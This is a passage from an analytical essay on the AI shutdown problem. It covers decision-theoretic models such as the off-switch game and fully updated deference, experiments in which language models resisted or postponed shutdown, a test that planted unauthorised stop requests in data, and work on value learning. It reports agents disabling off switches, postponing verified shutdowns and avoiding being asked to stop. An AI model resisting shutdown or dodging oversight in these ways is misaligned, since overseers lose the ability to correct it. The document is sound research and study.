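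The restriction affects the usual argument for expecting resistance, which is that staying on helps an agent achieve almost any goal. Thorstad points out that an existential catastrophe would also greatly hinder many goals. For example, an agent that wants people to be well has a reason to stop if carrying on would kill them. Showing that it would resist anyway requires further assumptions about what it values and how much.

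Thorstad's question is better than the original for somebody evaluating that argument, but somebody designing a delivery robot has a different question. She needs to be able to stop the robot when it blocks a fire exit, even though a blocked exit doesn't threaten humanity. She also can't easily build a robot that yields only in catastrophic circumstances, since she and the robot may both fail to recognise them.

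### What a request changes

Thornley proved that an agent satisfying his six conditions will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it would rather carry on. Thorstad observes that nobody in the theorem has asked the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. He therefore adds a step to the model in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. He thinks the request can change both what the agent believes and what it prefers.

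Suppose completing a delivery is worth 10 to the robot, being off is worth 0, and causing a disaster is worth −1,000. At first the robot thinks carrying on has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Carrying on is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99, so the robot would rather stay on. An urgent request to stop suggests that people have noticed a danger. If the request raises the probability of disaster to 5 per cent, carrying on is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, and the robot would rather be off. It would prefer to be off at any probability above about 1 per cent.

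This robot still satisfies all six of Thornley's conditions. It doesn't mind tampering as such, but it now wants to be off, so the theorem implies that it will press its own button. This helps explain why Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown. But the 2015 worry about an agent that wants to be off and can't reach its button remains, and the restated demands don't rule out harmful ways of getting other people to press it.

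The change in preferences works differently. An agent that cares about people's wishes may not mind tampering with its button when nobody has said anything, but may dislike doing so after someone has asked it to stop. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't mind tampering, so it no longer applies. This partly meets Strawson's standard. It identifies a doubtful condition and explains that the condition looked harmless because tampering doesn't disobey anybody in a model without requests.

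Both effects require an agent that cares about disasters or about what people want. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects catastrophic resistance has to argue that the agent will lack such concerns or be badly confused about them. His dog doesn't always obey, he says, but "he will not eat me". This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but Thornley wants a failsafe for agents whose goals have gone wrong. Such a failsafe can't rely on the agent's concern for people, since that concern may be what went wrong.

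It also helps to check the new model against the original failure. The delivery robot disabled its switch before anyone tried to use it. In Thorstad's model, the person speaks or stays silent before the agent acts, so the agent cannot prevent the request. His second demand forbids the agent from preventing it, but the model cannot represent a violation of that demand.

If we enlarge the model so that an agent can affect whether it receives a request, its reason for obeying affects whether it wants to be asked. An agent that treats requests as evidence of danger has a reason to keep listening, because a request might save it from causing a disaster. An agent that merely dislikes disobeying may prefer not to be asked. Thorstad's dog would most like to eat what it has picked up in peace, would next prefer to drop it when told, and would least like to eat it in defiance of an order. It therefore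 has a good reason to take the object behind the sofa before anyone notices. An agent that cared about what people would want if they knew everything wouldn't hide, but assuming that an agent cares about this is a stronger assumption than assuming that it obeys.

Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, but there he keeps the question and disputes an assumption. They consider an agent in a situation it never met in training, where it can shut down or move to other states that are also new to it. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that gives the best behaviour in training. Take a reward function that favours shutdown, and swap the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. The new function fits the training just as well, but a sufficiently patient agent that follows it won't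 shut down. Each such state allows another swap, so if there are many of them, most of the equally likely functions favour staying on.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. He argues that agents learn general concepts in training, so an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake. The agent may likewise have learned to honour requests to shut down. This is an attempted escape in the ordinary sense, and it depends on evidence about what trained systems do.

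### Language models that people ask to stop

Thorstad considers the available evidence too weak to support fears of catastrophe. In the most comprehensive study he discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

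Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that the model should shut down even if this interfered with its task reduced Grok 4's rate to 67 per cent, and giving the instruction priority over all others reduced it to 2 per cent.

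Thorstad objects that the task involved no significant harm, that this is one study of one task, and that the problem lies largely with one model. The last point is true only of the results with clearer instructions, since three models resisted without them. He also cites a follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They gave three leading models more explicit instructions, including how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. The models also didn't resist when told they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system.

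These results suggest that the models were trying to finish the task, and are at best weak evidence that they valued survival. But the delivery robot disabled its switch without valuing survival. It is more reassuring that a clear instruction can usually override the task, as Thorstad's argument about requests would lead us to expect.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested this on newer models and a wider range of tasks. They cut off a recording of an AI agent partway through its work, inserted a request to stop, and observed what a model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first use a tool to check whether the request carried a trusted operator's signature. They ran 63,000 trials with seven models, using two sets of programming tasks and recordings of real developers' sessions.

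With the signature check available, models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4 per cent on the developers' sessions. The researchers also ran the programming tasks without any way to check a request. In another test, they hid an unauthorised request in data that the model read during its task, which the model was supposed to ignore.

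| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check (Terminal-Bench 2) | Failed to comply, without check (Terminal-Bench 2) | Stopped by a hidden request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

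The low rates in the first column support Thorstad, and the other two show a drawback of replacing a button with a request. A request gives an agent a reason to stop only if the agent believes it comes from someone entitled to make it. Without a way to check, Qwen ignored nearly half of the genuine requests, while Gemini usually obeyed the hidden ones. A designer who relies on requests must therefore also make them hard to forge and easy to verify.

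In the developers' sessions, about 61 per cent of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted its work. Some failures were less serious than they sound, since in 18.5 per cent of the cases from these sessions the model agreed to stop without asking for more time but chose the action for postponing.

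Thorstad expects models to comply more readily when people explain why they should stop. The results are mixed. Models rarely ignored a message saying that the task had been cancelled, but a message about a production emergency had one of the highest failure rates on Terminal-Bench 2, usually because the models doubted it was genuine.

None of this tests what an agent would do if carrying on would cause a catastrophe. Biyani and colleagues also point out that their method tests whether a model complies with a request, so a model that manipulated its operator into never making a request would get a perfect score. They tested only goals given in the models' instructions, and a model that acquired harmful goals in training might resist more. The best recent evidence on requests therefore has the same gap as Thorstad's model, because neither gives the agent a chance to act before somebody asks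 it to stop.

### What becomes of the old question

Anyone who replaces a question with a better one has a duty to say what becomes of the old one. None of these philosophers states this as a rule, though Strawson's demand for an explanation comes close. The new answer might settle the old question or show that it rested on a mistake. If it does neither, the person who replaced the question should say that it is still open and who still needs an answer.

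Thorstad does much of this. He says he is leaving aside deception, the repair of broken safety measures, and people's ability to keep control of a system as it changes, all of which Soares and colleagues included in corrigibility. He also gives a reason for dropping the ban on causing shutdown. He doesn't claim that Thornley's broader question was a mistake, and he doesn't answer it.

He runs into difficulty when he uses his narrower question to judge designs meant to answer the broader one. If catastrophic resistance is unlikely, he suggests, developers may be accepting an unnecessary safety tax. That may be true of developers worried only about catastrophe. But the designer whose robot is blocking a fire exit has another reason to accept the tax, and she would need an answer to the broader question before giving up the protection.

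## Whether uncertainty about human preferences solves the shutdown problem

An urgent request can make Thorstad's robot want to be off, because the robot treats the request as evidence of danger. Thorstad traces this idea to "one standard solution" to the shutdown problem, which is to build a machine that wants whatever people want but is unsure what that is. Such a machine has a reason to let people stop it, because they know something it doesn't. Soares and colleagues dismissed a simple version of the idea in 2015 with their story about opiates and stimulants. A year later, researchers at Berkeley proved a theorem in its favour, and people still disagree about what the theorem achieved.

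### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a game between a person and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. She knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot can act without consulting her, for instance by disabling its off switch, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her either to allow it, which yields U, or to switch the robot off, which yields 0. The robot wants what is best for her, so both receive the same payoff.

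The game is a small case of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), a framework the same four researchers had introduced. In a CIRL game, a person and a robot share one reward function, which only the person knows, and the robot learns about it from her actions. Later papers call these assistance games.

Suppose the robot's action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A person who never errs will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Since waiting has the highest expected value, the robot does not disable its off switch.

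To get the general result, let π(U) be the probability that she lets an action of value U go ahead. What the robot gains by waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

A faultless person allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Compared with acting at once, waiting then avoids all the losses from bad actions. Compared with switching off, it captures all the gains from good ones. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts:

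Δ = min{E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0), E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0)}

Neither amount can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, both amounts are positive and waiting is strictly best. In the example they are 4 and 6, so the robot gains 4. Even a robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good gains 0.1 by waiting.

The robot gains from waiting because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the decision-theory theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

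Real people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer one time in ten, she allows a good action with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5, which is still better than acting at once. With an error rate of e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot waits as long as e is below 0.4, the chance that its own best guess is wrong. At other levels of confidence, the robot also waits as long as her error rate is below its own, provided the action is worth either 10 or −10. A robot that is 95 per cent sure will act without asking if her error rate is above 5 per cent.

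Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a similar result for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

Here π′ measures how steeply the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human judges well. The second term is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random.

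"The Off-Switch Game" argues that a robot shouldn't always wait for a human's decision. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on her own shouldn't show her a big red off switch. Designers also can't simply make the robot very unsure of everything. In the paper's simulations, giving the robot more uncertainty than the evidence warranted made it more likely to wait but less useful, and it lost more value when it had more actions to choose from.

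### Learning first and deciding alone

In this game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

Suppose the robot could find out U by watching her for a while. It would then take the action if it was good and drop it if it was bad, which is worth 6. If she never errs, waiting is worth the same, so the robot has no reason to disable its switch but no longer has a reason to keep it. If she errs one time in ten, waiting is worth only 5, so the robot would give up as much as 1 in value to disable the switch.

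The robot can also overrule her without secret research. If it asks three times and her errors are independent, the majority answer is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time, so following the majority is worth 5.72. But a robot that follows the majority will go ahead after two yeses even if her last answer is an order to stop.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, has made a general version of this objection. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that thinks one of three utility functions is correct and that its programmers know which. The AI starts pursuing the first, then sees the programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that the first was wrong and now considers the second and third equally likely.

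Suppose a plan suited to one of these two functions scores 10 on it and 0 on the other, a compromise scores 5 on both, and people left to themselves would score 7 on whichever is correct. Guessing and compromising are each worth 5 and shutting down is worth 7, so an AI choosing among these three shuts down, even though it could do better than people if it knew what they wanted. But the AI could also avoid being shut down, find out which function is correct, and pursue that one, which is worth 10. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still unsure.

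Arbital argues that making the AI believe it can't learn which function is correct wouldn't prevent this. The AI defers only because it thinks that people act differently depending on which function is correct, which means it can learn by watching them. If their behaviour gave it no evidence, it would have no reason to defer to them. Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve doesn't help, because the AI will average over the remaining possibilities and treat the average as a fixed utility function.

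The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports a reply to this argument that Stuart Russell made in an exchange with Yudkowsky. Russell also co-wrote the off-switch paper and founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He points out that staying on to observe is an action the robot can propose. Observing might do harm, for example if the robot is blocking a railway line, so the robot has a reason to let people stop it. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with it.

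Uncertainty about human preferences solves the shutdown problem when people press the button because of what the robot is doing at the time. But they may also press it because of what they expect the robot to do later. In Arbital's example, the AI can accept that its programmers were right to object to its first plan and still expect to do better than they would once it has found the correct plan.

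### When the true values are not on the list

So far the robot has ended up with the right values. Learning first gives the person 6 where waiting would have given her 5, so she loses control of the robot but gets a better result. But her true values may lie outside everything the robot considers possible. More evidence then only makes the robot more confident in the least bad of its wrong answers. It may still defer to her while choosing between those answers, but it will stop once it has settled on one.

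The blog post illustrates this with an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks for their favourite colour. When they say red, it kills everyone and makes red paperclips. Its uncertainty about the colour did not help the people trying to stop it.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017) works through a less fanciful case. A robot can choose a safe option worth 1 or a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which. There is a one in ten chance that the robot has a programming error that flips a sign, making it value the −50 outcome at 54. A faulty robot values the gamble at either 2 or 54, so it takes the gamble whatever she says. She therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, or 2.5 on average. The other 95 per cent can add at most 1.9 to her average,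 so she would be better off without the robot.

Giving her an off switch changes nothing if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot is sure that the gamble is good, so it treats her order to stop as one of her occasional mistakes. Hard-wiring the robot to obey helps. She can order the safe option and then a shutdown, which gets her 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will avoid situations in which the switch works if it can. Carey also tries compensating the robot for shutdown, as in utility indifference. This works if avoiding the switch would leave the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it would leave the robot slightly better off.

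In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how a robot might detect that its model of a person is wrong. In one proposal, the robot obeys the person for a trial period and checks whether it could have predicted her orders. If it couldn't, it defers to her from then on. Carey replies that the fault in the model may also affect the check. A robot that can't distinguish shutting down from some other action might predict her orders perfectly, in its own terms, and still do the wrong thing every time.

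None of this contradicts the original theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. Carey objects that people want a shutdown button for when everything else has failed, and that it shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being free of errors. He thinks it quite feasible to describe a better design, in which programmers can verify a small module that the robot has no reason to remove even when its other beliefs are badly wrong.

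### Weaker assumptions about the agent and the person

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, drops the assumption that the robot can be sure of learning what the person really prefers. He adapts an example from Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), in which an AI assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once has an expected value of 40. If Alice always answers correctly, asking her first has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob asks, but gains only 0.5.

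Now suppose Alice's answer misrepresents her preference with probability e, because Rob mishears her or she is lying or deceiving herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob books without asking if e is above about 1.2 per cent. For any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident Rob will do the same.

Neth also distinguishes learning from deferring. At an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob would lose nothing by listening to Alice, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. The theorem about free information implies that an agent should be willing to hear an answer before it chooses, but not that it should follow the answer.

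This may be reasonable if Rob's confidence is well founded. But that depends on Rob's *prior*, the probabilities it assigned before seeing any evidence. Neth observes that designers wanted the robot to be uncertain because they couldn't write down people's values correctly, and writing down a correct prior over those values is presumably just as hard.

He also questions whether the robot will want information. The theorem holds for agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes avoid information because it might mislead them. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should allow for mistakes. These arguments remove the guarantee, but they don't show how often a robot would refuse information. The example of the misleading answer is more worrying,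 since people often misreport their preferences.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), keep the faultless person and the well-meaning robot but drop the assumption that she knows everything relevant. In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has written is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

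| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for her approval, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. She can then infer from its waiting that the code is modern, which raises the average to 1¾. Under their best joint policy, therefore, the assistant bypasses her half the time.

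If the assistant could tell her which code it had written, she could approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones. This would be worth 2, and the assistant could always wait. But Garber and colleagues prove that when the channel is limited, letting the assistant say more can make it defer less. Giving the person more information can also make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if she knows only the first digit of the version number. If she knows the whole number, it acts alone on one type of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1⅓.

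Two general results have been proved about an assistant deferring to a person. The assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't, and it never needs to defer if the person knows nothing relevant that it doesn't. The second result applies to an AI that has learned everything it can from people.

Garber and colleagues note that earlier work had relaxed two further assumptions, that the game lasts for one round and that asking does not burden the person. Suppose a robot has a hundred rounds and two possible actions, and the person tells it to shut down when it proposes the first. The robot has learned only that the first action is bad, so it would rather stay on and propose the second. This problem goes away if the person can also answer "wait", because an order to shut down then means that neither action is worth taking. The burden of asking is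 harder to avoid. In the original example, waiting gains the robot 4, so if each question leaves the person worse off by 5 through lost time and annoyance, the robot will act without asking.

### The four tests

In the off-switch game, the robot can disable its switch, just as the delivery robot did, but it loses nothing by being stopped when the action is bad, so the model includes a reason for it to leave the switch on. The model doesn't include the option of learning from another source and then acting alone. If we add that option, the robot may disable its switch again.

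It is less clear that this is the same failure. The delivery robot disabled its switch to finish its task, regardless of what anyone wanted, while this robot does so to get the person 6 instead of 5. That might satisfy someone who fears harm, but not someone who fears losing control. Carey's faulty robot clearly fails on both counts, because it ignores an order to stop and leaves her 50 worse off. The shutdown button was meant for this kind of case, so anyone who judges escapes by failure cases should reject this one as an answer to the 2015 problem.

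The agents that Thornley proposes give up performance to be safe, but an agent that infers people's preferences can gain some. Milli and colleagues show that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on her underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows her literal orders. This approach relies on several assumptions, some of which can fail slightly without much harm. The robot in the first example still waits for a person who errs one time in ten. The assumption about the prior leaves less room for error, because a possibility with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Someone might reasonably accept that risk in a robot that books hotels but not in one that could change the climate.

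Nearly all the critics make the same objection, but they are not independent. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls uncertainty about rewards "not a full solution to corrigibility" and cites Carey. *Human Control* (2023), which Carey co-wrote, grants that CIRL meets all the 2015 criteria in some toy problems but warns that an inaccurate prior can lead an agent to ignore instructions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey for the same point. Carey had research support from MIRI, where the original objection came from.

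The proponents' own admissions are better evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the robot that disables its switch and learns elsewhere, and three of them helped to show how a wrong model of the person degrades performance. Russell also co-wrote the paper on partial information. So both sides agree that the theorem is correct and that it stops applying when its assumptions fail. The remaining disagreement, identified in the blog post, is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

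The best defence of the proposal is that it answers a better question. Soares and colleagues asked how to make an agent accept shutdown when it has a given, possibly mistaken utility function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their model "an alternative formulation", in which the robot tries to do what is best for the person, including stopping when that is best. According to Neth, Russell considers the result an important step towards "provably beneficial AI".

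On this view, an agent that knows our values has no reason to defer to us on questions of value, and we have no reason to want it to. Making it obey would only add our mistakes to its decisions, as a self-driving car would if it let a toddler drive. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even an agent that knows exactly what we value may lack some fact that we have, and so choose something we know to be disastrous. The off switch is still useful for telling the agent that it is making such a mistake.

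Russell adds that the agent's values needn't be perfect. He says that if they were 0.1 per cent off, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they could achieve unaided. The 99.9 per cent figure is true by definition, because he measures the error by its results. He would have to show that a small mistake in specifying people's values leads to a small loss. In Carey's example, a single wrong sign turns a loss of 50 into an apparent gain of 54.

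Yudkowsky agrees that a good enough rule for learning human values would produce an AI that nobody needed to stop, which he calls an aligned Sovereign. But he insists that it still wouldn't be corrigible, because it wouldn't let anyone correct the rule if it turned out to be wrong. Nothing in Russell's replies contradicts this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) brings the two questions closer together by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game, in which the robot can block or cause its own shutdown and the person can tell it that she wants it shut down. But the robot's payoff is still the satisfaction of her preferences, so it still needs to get them right. Russell's question may well be the better one for somebody who expects the learning rule to work, but the old question of how to keep an AI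 correctable in case the rule fails remains open.

### What would settle the dispute

Russell thinks an AI could become certain of terrible values only if its designers gave everything else a prior probability of zero, which they should never do. Yudkowsky replies that the danger doesn't require certainty. An AI will stop investigating when further evidence is no longer worth the effort of getting it, and will then act on the average of the remaining possibilities. He believes this average will be far from what people value under any learning rule anyone can currently state.

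Yudkowsky's claim covers every rule that people know how to state, so one working rule would refute it. According to Arbital, no formal proposal had survived even a first round of criticism as of 2017. Russell would have to produce a rule and show that its prior is broad enough. How far anyone can show this depends on how the system works.

In some systems, programmers write the prior down. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, the first method for solving assistance games at scale. Its developers demonstrated it in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. When the prior is written down, a researcher can check whether it gives a particular goal a positive probability. But even a long list can omit the goal that matters, and nobody has a full description of human values to compare it with.

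A language model has no such list. Neth observes that nothing in the design of these models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility, so researchers would have to infer a model's prior from its behaviour, if it has one at all. They could let the model observe a simulated person whose values were absent from its training, and check whether it comes to act on those values. If it does, its prior must have given them some probability, because evidence can't raise a probability of zero. This test would work for any values the researchers thought to try, but it couldn't show that the prior gives some probability to every set of values a person might have.

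A more direct test would copy Carey's example. Researchers could reverse part of what a system has learned to value, order it to stop, and see whether it does. They would also have to give it chances to avoid the order beforehand, since his faulty robot did that whenever it could. The experiments on shutdown requests included no such fault.

A system that passed all these tests would be strong evidence for Russell's approach, but it would not answer Yudkowsky, who wants an agent that accepts correction even when its prior is wrong. Carey's small verified module would do this if someone could build it. Arbital suggests an agent that expects its own conclusions to be wrong however much it learns, and expects people to do better without it. This is hard to make consistent, because an agent that knew its conclusions were wrong would ordinarily revise them. Arbital compares the difficulty to Death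 in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. Death, who predicts people very well, tells a man that he will choose wrongly whether he stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo. Some unusual decision theories can represent the man's situation, but it isn't clear that any of them would give an agent a reason to shut down.

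## Whether added assumptions rescue the learning of values from behaviour

Russell's approach needs a rule for inferring what people want from what they do, a task called *inverse reinforcement learning*, but an impossibility result stands in the way of any such rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't distinguish, for example, the woman who misread her train timetable from one who behaved the same way because she wanted to miss the train. They also argued that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help.

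### One chocolate, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in two parts. A *reward function*, R, gives a number to each action in each situation and so records what she wants. A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. Her *policy*, π, is what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π.

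Suppose a woman takes a chocolate whenever somebody offers her one. At least three pairs fit:

| Her reward | Her planner | What a machine serving that reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Taking is worth 1, declining 0 | Rational: picks the highest reward | Brings chocolate |
| Taking is worth −1, declining 0 | Perfectly irrational: picks the lowest reward | Keeps chocolate away from her |
| Both are worth 0 | Habit: takes chocolate whatever the reward | Neither |

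Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct pairs of these three kinds for any behaviour. Their first theorem needs only the idea in the last row. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner ignores the reward and produces the behaviour. So her behaviour rules out no reward function.

Watching the person for longer won't help, because the theorem already assumes that the machine knows what she would do in every situation. That includes her answer if asked whether she likes chocolate, and a perfectly irrational person would give whichever answer served her worst.

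This ignorance can lead to large losses. Suppose the chocolate is worth either 1 or −1 to her and going without is worth 0. A machine may lose her 1 whether it brings the chocolate or withholds it. If it tosses a coin to decide, she loses ½ on average whichever value is correct, and no policy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues: whatever a machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

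When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. A short program can compute the behaviour from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward. Another short program can construct the habit explanation from the behaviour by attaching a reward of zero, and short programs can also construct the other two explanations. Each of the three is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair, however complicated the person is. This holds in any reasonable programming language, though one could invent a language that abbreviates some favoured pair to a single digit.

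A similar argument applies to the correct pair. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back before acting, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only about two minus signs. Simplicity can therefore hardly distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is considerably more complex than the three in the table. A correct description of someone has to include the strength of each of her biases. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. One critic objected online that this shows only that people are complicated. A complicated mind could still be the shortest explanation of complicated behaviour, and the habit explanation, which has to contain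 all that behaviour, would then be slightly longer. The objection is fair, but even if the critic is right, the correct pair is shorter by only a few symbols, and a different programming language could reverse the result.

The critic added that the same argument would stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the universe. But physicists mainly want predictions, and can often leave open which of two equally good formulas is true. A value learner has to act on the values it infers, so it has to choose between equally good explanations of the behaviour.

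### Assuming that people are roughly rational

The usual escape is to assume a planner. *Noisy-choice* models, also known as Boltzmann-rational models, assume that people tend to choose better options but sometimes slip. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the standard formula for the probability of a choice c:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. For two options, a and b, the formula gives

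ln(P(a) / P(b)) = β × (E[U(a)] − E[U(b)])

so anyone who knows β can calculate the difference in value from how often she picks each. Suppose β is 1 and a woman takes fruit 70 per cent of the time and chocolate 30 per cent. The log odds are ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the model concludes that fruit is worth 0.85 more to her. If she does prefer fruit, the model has correctly treated the chocolate as a slip. It has also ruled out the perfectly irrational reading, which would need a negative β.

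Now suppose that she prefers fruit, but the shop keeps chocolate at eye level by the till, and she takes it by mistake 70 per cent of the time. The log odds are again 0.85, this time in favour of chocolate, so the model implies that she prefers chocolate. More observations strengthen the statistical support for this conclusion. Setting β to 2 halves the inferred preference to 0.42, but no positive β reverses it. The original failure recurs, and a machine using this model would order her more chocolate.

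*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly when this happens. If a person takes every option at least occasionally, the noisy-choice model is sure to identify her best options only if, in every situation, she takes them more often than any others. It doesn't matter how her mistakes are spread across the other options. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a less technical account of part of this work, gives the example of someone who usually does the best thing and otherwise acts at random. The model identifies her best options even though it is wrong about how she errs.

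The model may still rank everything below the best option wrongly. Suppose a man likes fruit most, then crisps, then chocolate, but takes fruit half the time, chocolate 30 per cent of the time and crisps 20 per cent. The model correctly puts fruit first, but when the fruit runs out, it recommends chocolate over crisps. Skalse and Abate prove that the model is sure to get the whole ranking right only if people really do choose by its formula, although its value for β may be wrong. A model that assumes perfect rationality loses this guarantee if people depart from that assumption in any way.

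Whether this escape works therefore depends on how often people's mistakes outnumber their good choices. Armstrong and Mindermann think noisy rationality is too strong an assumption because human errors are systematic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree, citing loss aversion, the framing of choices, and people's poor estimates of very high and low probabilities. Some researchers respond by building particular biases into the model. Skalse and Abate report an empirical study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of people led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that any list of biases will omit an important one.

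### Saying which behaviour counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions*, claims about what people want or what counts as rational that observing behaviour could not establish. They compare the need for these assumptions to Hume's point that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is". People constantly judge what others want and when others have made mistakes, and these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must already share some normative assumptions.

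Two assumptions are enough for the chocolate example. If people don't reliably choose what they like least, she isn't perfectly irrational, and if they usually want something, she isn't acting from pure habit. It is less clear how many assumptions are needed to learn all of a person's values. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* presented the result informally, and a reader replied that obvious assumptions would do. He had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which already counts against many absurd reward functions. Armstrong answered that ruling out a few leaves a great many others that are simpler than the right one, and that adding enough examples to exclude them all is in effect writing the reward function by hand.

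Another participant pointed out that assumptions that seem obvious can be false. For example, a designer might assume that people are better at getting what they want than they would be by acting at random. If human actions are, for reasons nobody understands, making a dystopian future more likely than random actions would, a machine with this assumption would mistake that error for a preference and conclude that people want dystopia.

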